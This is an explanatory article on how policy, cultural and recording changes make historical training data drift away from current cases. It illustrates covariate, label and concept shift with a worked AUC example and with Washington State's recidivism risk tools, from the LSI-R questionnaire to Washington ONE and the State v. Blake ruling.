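# Temporal drift in training data: when changes in policy, culture and reporting make historical data a poor guide

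## How a model's training data go out of date

Temporal drift is any change over time that makes the cases a predictive model is used on differ statistically from the cases used to build it. Courts, lenders, hospitals and child protection agencies all rely on predictive models. A probation office, for example, may use a risk assessment instrument, which sorts people by their estimated probability of a future event such as a new conviction. Its developers collect records from a span of past years, called the training period, and look for patterns that connect what officials knew about each person with what the person did next. They turn these patterns into a score. The score can then be used on new people, a stage called deployment, for a decade or more.

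Let X stand for the inputs, such as age and number of past convictions, and Y for the outcome, such as reoffending within three years. The model estimates P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. If 60% of the people in the training data with a certain age and record reoffended, the model gives a 60% probability for the next person with that age and record. Using this estimate for new people assumes that P(Y | X) has not changed, since a model "reflects the world as it was when the model was formed" (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015, *Characterizing Concept Drift*). Developers usually assume more than this, namely that X and Y together follow the same distribution in the training and deployment data. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) note in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* that real applications often violate this broader assumption.

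A model's training data are already somewhat old when the model is first used. A developer who wants to know whether people reoffend within three years has to wait three years to find out. Because of this outcome delay, everyone in the training data entered the dataset at least three years before the model's first use.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The joint probability of inputs and outcome splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

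P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same. Below, P₀ is the probability in the training period and P₁ is the probability at deployment.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the link between inputs and outcome stays the same:

P₀(X) ≠ P₁(X), with P₀(Y | X) = P₁(Y | X)

Suppose a shop predicts purchases from its customers' ages and incomes, and young families move into the neighbourhood. The shop now has more 30-year-old customers, but those on a given income buy the same things as before. The old model may still work, provided its predictions for 30-year-olds were already accurate, which is doubtful if the training data included only a handful of them.

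Label shift means that the outcome becomes more or less common while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same:

P₀(Y) ≠ P₁(Y), with P₀(X | Y) = P₁(X | Y)

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the usual example of a disease and its symptoms. More of a doctor's patients have flu in winter than in July. Flu causes the same fever and cough in both seasons, but the chance that a patient with a cough has flu changes.

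In concept shift, the same inputs imply a different probability of the outcome:

P₀(Y | X) ≠ P₁(Y | X)

Webb and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that uses a model to classify returns as compliant or non-compliant. When the legislature abolishes a deduction, a return that claims it becomes a violation, even if an identical return was compliant the year before.

The definitions overlap. In the flu example P(Y | X) changes too, since a cough is more likely to mean flu in January than in July. A table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists P(Y | X) as changing under label shift for this reason, so under the loosest definition of concept shift, every label shift is also a concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues keep the categories apart by adding conditions. They apply the term covariate shift only where the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift (which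 they call "prior probability shift") only where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Webb and colleagues doubt that real problems fit these categories so neatly, because some inputs cause the outcome, some are effects of it, and others only share a cause with it. Reoffending seems hard to classify in this way, because a long criminal record is not an effect of a future crime and may be less a cause of that crime than a product of the same circumstances.

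A more useful dividing line is the base rate, the share of a population in which the outcome occurs. If a new base rate accounts for the whole change in P(Y | X), the shift is label shift. Otherwise, the link between inputs and outcome has itself changed, which is concept shift. Webb and colleagues give the example of a factory that makes two products in equal numbers, with 10% of each defective. The factory then halves the defect rate of one product. The overall rate drops from 10% to 7.5%, which looks like label shift, but the improved product's share of all defects also falls, from half to a third. Because the mix of products among defective items has changed, a model that adjusted only for the lower overall rate would predict 7.5% for both products, when the true rates are 5% and 10%.

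Sorting shifts into kinds matters because no method can adapt a model without some assumption about what has stayed the same. The textbook chapter illustrates this with an absurd case in which, from tomorrow, everyone calls cats "dogs" and dogs "cats". The model would receive the same pictures as before, but all its answers would be wrong, and nothing in the pictures would show that the labels had changed.

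### Recording change

In these formulas, Y is the recorded outcome, and no variable represents what actually happened. The model therefore learns to predict the record. In a tool that predicts reoffending, the record is an arrest or conviction in a database, and in a hospital model it may be a billing code.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known algorithm for allocating health care, whose developers used patients' past costs as a stand-in for their need. Health services had historically given Black patients too few resources, so their costs were low relative to their need, and the algorithm systematically underestimated how ill they were. In that case, the gap between the records and the truth existed from the start. Recording change occurs when that gap changes because people report, count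 or code things differently, even if the world has stayed the same.

If a state raises its speed limit from 65 to 70 miles an hour and everyone drives exactly as before, speeding tickets will fall. Suppose an insurer uses a model to predict tickets. To its analysts, who have only the ticket database, drivers will appear to have become more careful. A few years later, the change will also affect the model's inputs, because past tickets help predict new ones. A driver with a clean record under the new limit may drive just like one who had two tickets under the old limit.

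In the United States, for example, reported maternal mortality rose after death certificates added a checkbox for whether a woman who died was pregnant or had recently been pregnant. *Pregnancy checkbox on death certificates tied to increase in reported rates*, from HealthDay, describes a study which found that the checkbox explained much of the increase before the COVID-19 pandemic. Anyone who fitted a model to the earlier certificates and tested it on the later ones would have seen an apparent rise in risk, largely because the form had changed.

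A change in how data are recorded needs no formula of its own, because it appears in the data as one of the other shifts. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, trace both label shift and concept shift to changes in how people measure or describe predictors and outcomes. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the data alone whether behaviour or recording has changed, and also needs to know how the form used to collect the data has changed over time.

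### Where the shifts come from, and how fast

A new policy may change who enters the data. If a city starts sending first-time offenders to counselling, the people left on probation have longer records, a change called covariate shift. Policy may also change the outcome for the same person. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, mention in vitro fertilisation, where European clinics have come under pressure to transfer fewer embryos per treatment and now freeze more for later. A model that fits older treatments may therefore misstate a couple's chance of a birth today.

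Cultural changes, unlike changes in law, seldom have a recorded date. The textbook chapter lists job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness among the categories whose meaning changes with usage. People also adapt to the model. In a hypothetical example from the chapter, a lender discovers that borrowers who wear Oxford shoes repay their loans and borrowers who wear sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this, every applicant wears Oxfords, but none has become a better credit risk.

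One event can cause several shifts at once. During the pandemic, hospitals began to see a new disease and record it with new diagnosis codes. According to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, models trained on earlier codes got worse from 2020 onwards. The mix of codes had changed, which is covariate shift, and so had the relations between codes, which points to concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) set aside cases where P(X) and P(Y | X) both change, because they considered them rarer than the pure kinds of shift and impossible to solve. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, write instead that shifts rarely occur in isolation, and the pandemic fits their view better.

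The pace of drift also varies. Sudden drift replaces one pattern with another at a definite moment, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives new market regulations as an example. Webb and colleagues describe a gradual case, in which credit cards with chips changed the possible kinds of fraud, but the new kinds spread only as fast as customers received the cards. Recurring drift brings back an old pattern. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives the example of fraud that jumps every year around Black Friday. Older data can be the better guide here, since last November may resemble this November more than October does.

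Whether a drift counts as sudden or gradual depends on the timescale. Webb and colleagues call a drift sudden if it is over within some maximum time, which they leave open because a sensible value differs between fields. A month is a short time in prison statistics but a long time on a stock exchange. Even a law with a fixed start date does not always produce a clean break in the data. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes gradual drift as a period in which an old and a new process generate data side by side. A court produces this kind of mixture while it is still hearing cases about offences committed before the new law.

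### AUC, calibration and a worked example

Drift can ruin a risk model's calibration without changing its AUC. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among people given a 10% risk, for example, about 10 in 100 should turn out to have the outcome. The AUC, which medical papers often call the C-statistic, is the chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted probability leaves it unchanged.

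This matters when a decision depends on a threshold. Van Calster and colleagues compare two tools for predicting ten-year risk of heart disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, using a validation study of two million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC (0.776, against 0.771 for QRISK2-2011) but overestimated risk, so a doctor who chose by AUC would have picked the tool that leads to overtreatment. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would qualify under NICE Framingham, compared with 110 under QRISK2-2011.

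A hypothetical tool for predicting reoffending shows how drift produces this. It is far simpler than Washington State's tool, the first case discussed below, and gives each person a score of either high or low. The training data cover 1,200 people, 600 with each score. In the high group 360 people (60%) reoffend, and in the low group 120 (20%) do. The base rate is therefore 480 out of 1,200, or 40%.

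Now look at the same people by outcome. Of the 480 who reoffend, 360 scored high, which is three-quarters. Of the 720 who do not, 240 scored high, which is one-third. These two fractions are all that the AUC needs. Draw one person at random from each side:

- The reoffender scores high and the other person low with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.
- They tie with probability (3/4 × 1/3) + (1/4 × 2/3) = 5/12, and half of that is 5/24.
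- The AUC is 1/2 + 5/24 = 17/24, or about 0.71.

Years later, the base rate has fallen to 25%. The inputs typical of each outcome have not changed, so this is pure label shift. Among 1,200 new people, 300 reoffend and 900 do not. Three-quarters of those who reoffend (225 people) score high, as do one-third of those who do not (300 people). The high group now has 525 people, of whom 225 (43%) reoffend. The low group has the remaining 675, of whom 75 (11%) reoffend.

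The AUC is still 17/24, because the fractions of three-quarters and one-third have not changed. But the tool still gives probabilities of 60% and 20%, so it predicts 450 reoffenders among the 1,200 people when there are 300. A check of the AUC alone misses this error, as discussed under *Detecting drift*. Once someone knows the new base rate, a short formula can correct both percentages (see *Correcting for drift*).

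That result holds only if the shift is label shift. The recorded base rate can also fall from 40% to 25% in other ways, and each changes the data differently. Courts may now send the tool far fewer high-scoring people (covariate shift). A treatment programme may halve reoffending in the high-scoring group but have no effect on the low-scoring group (concept shift). Or behaviour may be unchanged, but the police record only five of every eight reoffenders (recording change).

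| What changed | High group: recorded reoffenders | Low group: recorded reoffenders | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (training period) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 0.71 |
| Label shift | 225 of 525 (43%) | 75 of 675 (11%) | 0.71 |
| Covariate shift | 90 of 150 (60%) | 210 of 1,050 (20%) | 0.62 |
| Concept shift | 180 of 600 (30%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 0.57 |
| Recording change | 225 of 600 (37.5%) | 75 of 600 (12.5%) | 0.67 |

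Under covariate shift, the AUC drops noticeably even though both of the tool's percentages are still exactly right. Under recording change, the percentages match people's behaviour but not the records, which are the only data available for checking them.

Something close to label shift happened in England in the spring of 2020. Williamson, Tazare and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population*, used the health records of almost 12 million adults, of whom 7,999 died of COVID-19 in the 100 days from 1 March. One of their models predicted the risk of such a death within 28 days from personal characteristics such as age and existing illness, but did not account for how widely the virus was circulating. Between the first 28-day window they examined and the next, the observed risk rose tenfold, from 0.0038% to 0.0374%, while the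 average predicted risk stayed at 0.0038%. In a stricter test, they refitted the model without the last 28 days of the study and applied it to those days. It ranked people by risk very well, with an AUC of 0.94, but predicted an average risk of 0.0037% when the observed figure was 0.0104%.

Age and illness still separated those who died from those who did not, while the level of infection raised or lowered everyone's risk. The researchers also built models that included estimates of current infection, and over the whole study these came much closer to the observed risks. But when they fitted the best of these models without the last 28 days of data, it overestimated the risk for that period instead, predicting 0.0195%, nearly twice the true figure, because the epidemic had entered a phase unlike any in the data used to fit it.

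## Washington State's recidivism tools, 1999 to 2017

Until 1999, staff at the Washington State Department of Corrections had no formal tool for estimating who would reoffend and relied on professional judgement (Bagdon-Cox and Adams, 2023, *Overview of the Washington ONE Risk Assessment Tool*). That year the state legislature passed the Offender Accountability Act, which required the department to classify people convicted of felonies by their risk of future offending and the harm they had already done, and to put more staff and money into supervising the higher classes. Because its budget was limited, the department would have less to spend on everyone else. A person's risk score would therefore help determine how closely the state supervised them after release.

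The Act applied to crimes committed from July 2000, and the department began classifying people under it in 2001. The legislature directed the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, a research body it had created in 1983, to find out whether the Act reduced reoffending. Most of the evidence about Washington's tools comes from the institute's reports. The institute also designed the second tool, so for several years it was testing its own work.

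### The first tool: a Canadian questionnaire

The department started with the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a questionnaire that Canadian researchers developed in the 1980s. Its 54 items cover ten areas, including criminal history, work, money, family, friends, drugs and attitudes, and a higher total means a higher risk. The department combined this total with its own measures of past harm to sort people into four levels of supervision. Earlier studies supported the questionnaire, but none had used people from Washington.

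*Washington's Offender Accountability Act* (Washington State Institute for Public Policy, 2003) tested the LSI-R questionnaire on 22,533 people who entered the community from prison or on a sentence of supervision between January 1999 and June 2000. Within 24 months, about 26% had a new felony conviction. The questionnaire predicted these convictions with an AUC of 0.66. Criminal history, one of its ten areas, had an AUC of 0.67 on its own, slightly better than the full questionnaire, while the items on emotional and personal problems had an AUC of only 0.51. Adding other readily available information to the questionnaire raised the AUC to 0.77.

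The institute also compared men leaving Washington's prisons with the Canadian men in the questionnaire's published figures. Among those with low-to-moderate scores, 33% of the Washington men were back in custody within a year, close to the Canadian 31%. The rates differed more at the extremes, where low scorers returned more often in Washington (18%, against 12% in Canada) and high scorers less often (67%, against 76%). For women, the institute compared only the scores. The lowest band included 51% of the Canadian prisoners but only 8% of those in Washington, a difference so large that the Canadian sample was little guide to how the questionnaire would perform for women in Washington.

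In the 2003 results, the felony reoffending rate rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each extra point on the questionnaire, with no sudden jump. The data therefore gave no obvious cutoff between low and high risk, and people just above and just below any line officials drew would have similar risks of reoffending.

### How the static risk instrument works

The department asked the institute for a new tool based on criminal records, and the institute built one in 2006. It is called a static risk instrument because it leaves out things that treatment can change, such as drug dependency. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy (2007), in a further report titled *Washington's Offender Accountability Act*, lists its 26 factors:

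- age at the current sentence, and sex
- four counts from the juvenile record: felonies, violent felonies, sex felonies and commitments to a juvenile institution
- the number of commitments to the Department of Corrections
- nine counts of adult felony sentences: homicide, sex offences, violent property crime, assault, domestic violence, weapons, property, drugs and escape
- nine similar counts of adult misdemeanours, including alcohol offences
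- violations of a sentence or of supervision

Each factor has a value. Age, for example, runs from 0 for people aged 60 or over to 6 for those under 18. The analysts used regression to choose the factors and find a weight for each, then rounded the weights to whole numbers so that the formula would not fit one sample too closely. The formula multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results to produce three scores, one for any new felony, one for a property or violent felony, and one for a violent felony. A factor can affect each score differently. For example, a past drug felony adds 6 points to the any-felony score, subtracts 2 from the property/violent score and does not change the violent score.

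Fixed cut-offs then turn the three scores into one of five levels. The rules apply in this order:

1. A violent score of 38 or more means high violent risk.
2. Otherwise, a property/violent score of 50 or more means high property risk.
3. Otherwise, an any-felony score of 64 or more means high drug risk.
4. Otherwise, a property/violent score of 38 or more means moderate risk.
5. Everyone else is low risk.

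Imagine a man of 35 on his second commitment to the department, with two drug felonies, one property misdemeanour and two recorded violations of supervision. His any-felony score is

20 + (3 × 5) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (2 × 6) + (1 × 4) + (2 × 5) = 70

The 20 is a constant, and the other terms are for age, sex, commitments, drug felonies, the misdemeanour and the violations. His property/violent score is 39 and his violent score is 25, so he is a high drug risk. If nobody had entered the two violations in the database, his scores would be 60, 33 and 23, and he would be low risk, skipping the moderate level.

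In the institute's 2007 test, the risk levels separated people fairly well. Within three years, 16% of the low-risk group had a new felony conviction, compared with 24% at moderate risk, 47% at high drug risk, 53% at high property risk and 57% at high violent risk.

### Testing the tool on later releases

The institute fitted the formula to 308,423 observations, covering everyone who left prison or jail, or began community supervision, from 1986 to March 2000. It then tested the formula on 51,648 observations from 2001 to September 2002. The department put the tool into use in August 2008. Drake and Barnoski (2009) tested it again on a somewhat later group in *New Risk Instrument for Offenders Improves Classification Decisions*.

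| Sample | Entered the community | Outcomes complete by | Size | AUC, any felony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | 1986 to March 2000 | March 2004 | 308,423 | 0.756 |
| Validation | 2001 to September 2002 | September 2006 | 51,648 | 0.742 |
| Second test | July 2001 to June 2004 | June 2008 | 56,547 | 0.726 |

Everyone in the construction sample had thus entered the community before the department began classifying people under the Act in 2001. But the institute followed each person for three years. For people released in 1998 or later, part of that time fell after the Act's passage, and for the last of them it continued into 2003.

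The institute concluded from the first two rows that its classification "can be generalized to future cohorts of offenders with little loss in accuracy". That is fair for the cohort it tested. The AUC for violent felonies also fell only slightly, from 0.745 to 0.732. A formula with 26 factors is unlikely to fit many chance patterns in 308,423 observations, so the small drop in AUC probably reflects some real change in the people or the records. The 14-year construction sample also helps the formula generalize, because the formula already averages over a good deal of change.

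The inference from there to "future cohorts" is much weaker. The validation period began nine months after the construction period ended and finished within two and a half years of it. When the department started using the tool, the newest construction record was more than eight years old. A test over a short gap shows that the formula still works after a little drift, but not how well it will work under future laws. Between the validation period and August 2008, the legislature ended supervision for certain low-risk property offenders, changed sentence lengths for drug crimes and put $48 million into treatment and prevention programmes. The analysts could have run a harder test with the same records by fitting the formula to releases from 1986 to 1992 and trying it on those from 2001 and 2002, a gap about as long as the one the department would face.

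The AUC of 0.726 in Drake and Barnoski's second test continues the decline, although the sample overlaps with the validation sample by 15 months and includes only people whom the department had classified under its old system. The AUC for violent felonies hardly changed, at 0.730. Drake and Barnoski gave as a reason for the lower figures that recorded violations of supervision had fallen significantly since the Act took effect. They thought the cause was probably the department's data entry rather than a sudden improvement in behaviour.

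That changed how an important input to the tool was recorded. Violations can add up to 25 points to the any-felony score, more than any other factor except age. As with the speeding tickets described earlier, a record with no violations no longer meant what it had in the training data. Some people, like the man with the two missing violations, may have been placed in a lower level only because of this change, though the published results do not include a count of them.

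Even so, the new tool did better than the one it replaced. When Drake and Barnoski reduced both systems to four levels and compared them on the same 56,547 people, the new one had an AUC of 0.704 for felonies, compared with 0.605 for the old one. A department choosing between the two would have been right to choose the newer tool, even though it relied on old data.

### What the AUCs leave out

As in the worked example of label shift above, none of these AUCs would reveal a change in the base rate. The institute presented this as a strength in its 2003 report, because it wanted to compare predictions of felonies in general with predictions of violent felonies, which are much rarer. Ignoring the base rate is useful for that comparison, but it doesn't help detect drift.

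The validation results for men and women also show that the AUC can fail to reveal overestimated risk, even without any passage of time. For violent felonies, the AUC was a little higher for women (0.722) than for men (0.701), so by that measure the tool worked slightly better for women. Yet among people at the high violent level, 16% of the women had a new violent felony conviction, compared with 23% of the men. The institute pointed out that the tool overestimated women's risk of violence.

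A better check for drift is to compare reoffending within each level over time. The published figures allow this over a short period for people leaving prison. In the validation sample, 59% of those at the high violent level and 14% of those at low risk had a new felony conviction, compared with 60% and 13% in Drake and Barnoski's group. So the levels still corresponded to about the same reoffending rates for people released up to mid-2004, despite the trouble with recorded violations.

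How much calibration matters depends on how the department uses the scores. Under the Act, the department is meant to concentrate on the riskiest people. A correct ranking is enough for that if officials decide in advance how many people they can supervise closely. Washington's tool instead assigns people to levels using fixed cut-offs. If criminal records generally grow longer, more people pass 38 or 64 points, and the top levels grow even if the number of officers does not.

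### Four years to learn an outcome

The institute could not simply have used newer data, because a person's outcome is not final until four years after they enter the community. In the static instrument's tests, reoffending means a new felony, committed within 36 months of entering the community, that leads to a conviction in a Washington court. The analysts then allow another 12 months for the courts to finish the case.

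The last people in the validation sample entered the community in September 2002, so their four years ended in September 2006. The institute built the tool that year, so its test data were about as recent as the rule allowed. When the department began using the tool in August 2008, the most recent people with complete outcomes had entered the community in August 2004. The first people the department scored with it would not have complete outcomes until August 2012, and by then the department had switched to a revised version.

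A shorter follow-up is possible, but it misses some reoffending. Washington's research standards require at least 24 months for adults, the period the Washington State Institute for Public Policy used in 2003. In *Washington State Adult and Juvenile Recidivism Trends* (2019), the institute found that among adults who reoffended within three years of a court case, about 64% did so in the first year and 86 or 87% by the end of the second. These figures were nearly the same for the 1995 and 2014 cohorts. A one-year follow-up would therefore miss about a third of those who reoffend within three years, and it would still require the extra year for cases to go through the courts.

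Recidivism takes longer to measure for some crimes. When the Washington State Institute for Public Policy (2006) studied new sex offences, it allowed five years for reoffending and another year for the courts to process cases. The department did not start using the LSI-R until 1999, so the institute could test the questionnaire only on people from a single year.

### Did reoffending rates change?

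Aos and Barnoski (2005) reported a slight drop in reoffending after the Offender Accountability Act, which they called promising, but they warned that it was too early to credit the Act. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's final report on the Act's outcomes (2010) covered a longer period. About 30% of people who entered the community in the 1991 fiscal year had a new felony conviction within 36 months, compared with 37% of the 2005 cohort. Most of the increase came before the Act, and the rates levelled off or fell from about 2002.

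The institute attributed most of the long rise to a change in who was entering the community. Using the static tool's factors, excluding the unreliable count of violations, it estimated that the average risk of a new felony conviction was 42% for people leaving prison before the Act and 51% for those leaving afterwards. For people sentenced directly to supervision, the estimate rose from 31% to 34%. This is covariate shift, and a tool based on criminal records can account for it because a longer record produces a higher score.

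In the report's charts, predicted and actual rates run close together from 1991 to 2005. This match was almost guaranteed, because the predictions come from a new regression that the analysts fitted to the same cohorts, with extra terms for the passing years. It is therefore weaker support than it appears for the institute's view that the tool predicts statewide rates quite accurately. The regression is more informative about concept shift, because its yearly terms measure how much the risk changed for people with the same scores and characteristics. For felonies, the general trend was tiny. For someone with a 35% risk, it was a fall of about 0.15 of a percentage point a year, with a further fall of roughly 0.3 of a point a year after the Act. This suggests that the link between record and reoffending was fairly stable over the years the institute could observe.

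Rates of violent and drug reoffending changed more. The analysts simulated what reoffending rates in the later cohorts would have been without the changes since 2002. In the simulation, 12% of the 2005 cohort had a new violent felony conviction, while the actual figure was 10%. Among all those leaving prison after the Act, the simulated rate of new drug convictions was 30% and the actual rate was 25%.

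The institute did not claim that the Act had caused these improvements. Other laws had changed at the same time, and the Act had also changed how closely the state watched people, which affects how many crimes come to light. Among people sentenced to community supervision, those at the highest supervision level had more new felony convictions than the simulation predicted (42%, against 37%), and those at the lowest level had fewer (23%, against 28%). This pattern could have arisen because officers detected more crime among the people they watched most, or because the old classification had picked up real differences in risk that criminal records miss. The institute called the results ambiguous, and conviction data alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

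The 2019 series continues to 2014, and its trend differs by group. Reoffending generally declined from 1995 among all adults with a criminal case in court. Among people leaving prison, who are closer to the population the tool was designed for, it rose to a peak in 2003 and was back at its 1995 level by 2014.

An analyst who looked only at the overall reoffending rate would have seen almost no drift between 1995 and 2014, because two large changes offset each other. The people leaving prison had worse records, but a person with a given record was less likely to have a new felony conviction. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy sorted each year's prison releases with the revised version of the static tool. It placed 839 of 4,373 people (19%) at the high violent level in 1995, and 3,659 of 7,797 (47%) in 2014. Over the same period, felony reoffending fell at every level: by 12%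 at high violent risk, 9% at high non-violent risk, 2% at moderate risk and 4% at low risk. (The report does not make clear whether these are percentage points or percentages of the original rate.)

For the static tool, this suggests that reoffending rates from around 2002 would have been too high for many people released ten years later. The series does not show that the tool's age harmed anyone, because it has no data on how the department treated the people it classified or how many of them a tool with newer data would have placed in a different level.

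### The revision and the 2009 law

Soon after 2008 the department adopted the revised version, known as SRA2. The original formula subtracted 5 points from the any-felony score for a homicide conviction and 4 for an adult sex felony. People with such convictions did have fewer new felony convictions than others, but a formula that lowers a person's score for a homicide is hard to defend to the staff who have to use it. The revision removed the negative weights. It also predicted reoffending over two years instead of three, which would shorten the wait for complete outcomes from four years to three.

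In 2009, as Bagdon-Cox and Adams explain, the legislature required the department to use the tool that the institute recommended as having "the highest degree of predictive accuracy". This wording does not specify how to measure accuracy. If the institute used AUC, as it had in its earlier reports, the department would have to change tools when another tool ranked people better, but could keep one whose ranking held up even if its predicted percentages went out of date. Comparing tools also requires people whose outcomes are known, so the institute could identify only the tool that was most accurate for people released several years earlier. The same law changed the conditions in which any tool would be used by replacing the ranges for community supervision terms with set terms for each type of offence.

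In 2012 the department asked the institute to compare SRA2 with a possible replacement. The institute found the new tool more accurate, and in December 2017 the department began replacing SRA2 with it, calling it Washington ONE. A little over three years later, the state's supreme court struck down the drug possession law in *State v. Blake*.

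## Washington after the drug possession law was struck down

The Washington ONE (Offender Needs Evaluation) has been the state's risk tool since December 2017. Washington State University and the Department of Corrections developed it between 2013 and 2016 from the department's own records, which date from years when possessing drugs was a felony. The tool keeps the criminal history items of the earlier static tools and adds factors that can change, such as housing, work, friends and drug use. It has 106 items with roughly 700 possible responses (Saxe, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Risk Level Classification Drift*). A case manager reads the person's file, interviews them and fills in the answers.

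The tool has eight formulas, four for men and four for women. In each set, one formula predicts any new felony and the other three predict violent, property and drug felonies. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Washington Offender Needs Evaluation* (2021) explains how the scores combine. A person who crosses all three high-risk thresholds, for violence, property and drugs, is "high diverse". Anyone else who crosses at least one is classified by the most serious one, with violence first, then property, then drugs. People who cross none are moderate or low risk, depending on their any-felony score. The department chose cut-offs that kept the share of people at each level close to what it had been under the previous tool.

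### The ruling and the new statutes

In 2016, police in Spokane arrested Shannon Blake, and a jail officer found a small bag of methamphetamine in the coin pocket of her jeans. Blake testified that a friend had bought the jeans secondhand and given them to her two days earlier. Possession was a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, and the prosecution did not have to prove that she knew about the drugs.

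On 25 February 2021 the state's supreme court held in *State v. Blake* that this law violated the due process clauses of the state and federal constitutions. The majority wrote that no other state had such a law (opinion available from Washington Courts). Because the court voided the entire statute, the ruling also applied to people who knew what they were carrying. It opened convictions as far back as 1971 to challenge.

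The legislature responded with a temporary law and then a permanent one. Within 28 months, the legal status of simple possession (having drugs without dealing in them) changed three times:

| Period | Simple possession |
| --- | --- |
| Until 25 February 2021 | Felony, even without knowledge |
| Until 13 May 2021 | No state penalty |
| Until 1 July 2023 | Misdemeanour, if the person knew |
| Since 1 July 2023 | Gross misdemeanour, if the person knew |

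The temporary law set a maximum penalty of 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, according to a summary by the Washington State Legislature. For a person's first two arrests, the authorities had to offer a referral to treatment instead of a jail booking. The permanent law also covers knowing use of drugs in public, according to MRSC, a nonprofit that advises Washington's local governments.

### What counts as a new drug felony

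Washington's tools predict new felony convictions. A man on supervision who was caught with heroin for his own use in 2019 and convicted counted as a reoffender. If the same thing happened in 2024, he would not, because the conviction would be for a gross misdemeanour. This change in recording looks like concept shift in the data, because people with the same inputs are now less likely to be convicted of a new felony.

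Drug felonies are now a small part of the courts' work. The Washington State Caseload Forecast Council's *Statistical Summary of Adult Felony Sentencing Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) counts 899 drug sentences among 15,370 felony sentences. Sentences for dealing rose 10.7% from the year before and other drug sentences rose 58.7%, for an overall increase of 14.5%. These percentages imply that dealing accounted for about nine in ten drug sentences that year.

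The change does not affect everyone's predicted risk equally. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy published reoffending rates for each input when it tested the static tool on people who entered the community in 2001 and 2002. The last column below subtracts new drug felonies from all new felonies:

| Past drug felonies | Any new felony within three years | New drug felony | All other new felonies |
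| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.5% | 4.6% | 23.9% |
| One | 35.2% | 12.7% | 22.5% |
| Two | 46.4% | 21.3% | 25.1% |
| Three or more | 57.5% | 32.2% | 25.3% |

People with three or more drug felonies were twice as likely as people with none to have a new felony conviction. Almost all of the difference came from new drug felonies. These rates are not adjusted for age or the rest of a person's record, and the institute did not separate possession from dealing. Still, if a large share of the new drug felonies were for possession, a history of drug convictions is now a much weaker sign of a future felony than it was in the training data.

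The static tool's "high drug" level would have been affected most. In the same test, 47% of people at that level had a new felony conviction, and 25% had one for drugs. In the extreme case, if all the drug convictions were for possession, the new law would cut the group's rate to 22% and the moderate group's from 24% to 18%, leaving the two levels only four percentage points apart. The true effect must be smaller, because some of these people were dealing. Even so, the ranking of people would change along with the overall rate, so correcting the base rate alone would not be enough.

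Outcome data for several years also mix the old law with the new. Someone who left prison in February 2019 and was followed for three years spent the first two under the felony law and most of the third when possession either carried no penalty or was a misdemeanour.

### Erasing past convictions

The institute's 2007 report defined static risk factors as ones that cannot decrease, because a criminal record "will always be a part of an offender's history". The institute repeated the point in December 2021, writing that the number of prior convictions "will only ever increase", although courts had by then been erasing possession convictions for months.

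Courts vacate (cancel) these convictions one order at a time. The Washington State Department of Corrections explains in *Blake Decision* that it cannot correct a judgment itself and has to wait for a court to vacate the conviction. In most cases, the convicted person has to request this. Buhain (2026) reports in *Five years since the Blake decision in Washington state* that about 170,000 convictions had been vacated by August 2026. Official estimates of the number of cases affected by the ruling range from 330,000 to 600,000, so courts have cleared between about 28% and 52% of them.

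Progress in vacating convictions depends heavily on the county. By July 2025, only six of the state's 39 counties had vacated more than half of their eligible convictions. Among people now in prison, 2,142 have had drug charges vacated and 4,093 are still waiting. People in prison have to file by mail, often by hand, and each county has its own procedure. A state unit has vacated 10,000 or 11,000 cases without requiring the convicted person to take part. But the legislature has cut the main fund for this work in cities and counties from $51 million to $6 million in the current two-year budget.

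This makes the count of past drug felonies an inconsistent input for a model. Two people with the same history can have counts of zero and three, and so different scores, because their convictions come from different counties. A count of zero used to mean that a person had no drug felonies in Washington. It now also covers people whose convictions were vacated, a group that did not exist when the developers fitted the weights.

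### How the department rescores people

A guide from the Washington State Department of Corrections (2023) sets out what staff do when an order arrives:

1. Records staff update the person's criminal conviction record so that the vacated conviction no longer counts.
2. The case manager updates the Washington ONE.
3. If the level falls to moderate or low, a central team reviews the assessment.
4. If the level has changed, staff check again whether and how closely the department should supervise the person.

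The last step can end supervision or reduce it, for example from three meetings a month to one. Courts handle old convictions by case number, so a person with convictions in three cases may go through the procedure three times. By December 2022 the department had processed more than 25,000 orders affecting more than 16,000 people. By March 2025, according to the Washington State Department of Corrections' *Resentencing Impacts to DOC*, the number of orders since 2021 had passed 56,000, though this may include some resentencing unrelated to *Blake*. These counts do not show how many people moved to a different risk level.

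A court may also recalculate someone's sentence to exclude an old possession conviction without vacating the conviction itself. The department then leaves the conviction in the person's history, so the risk score still counts it even though the law it was based on is void.

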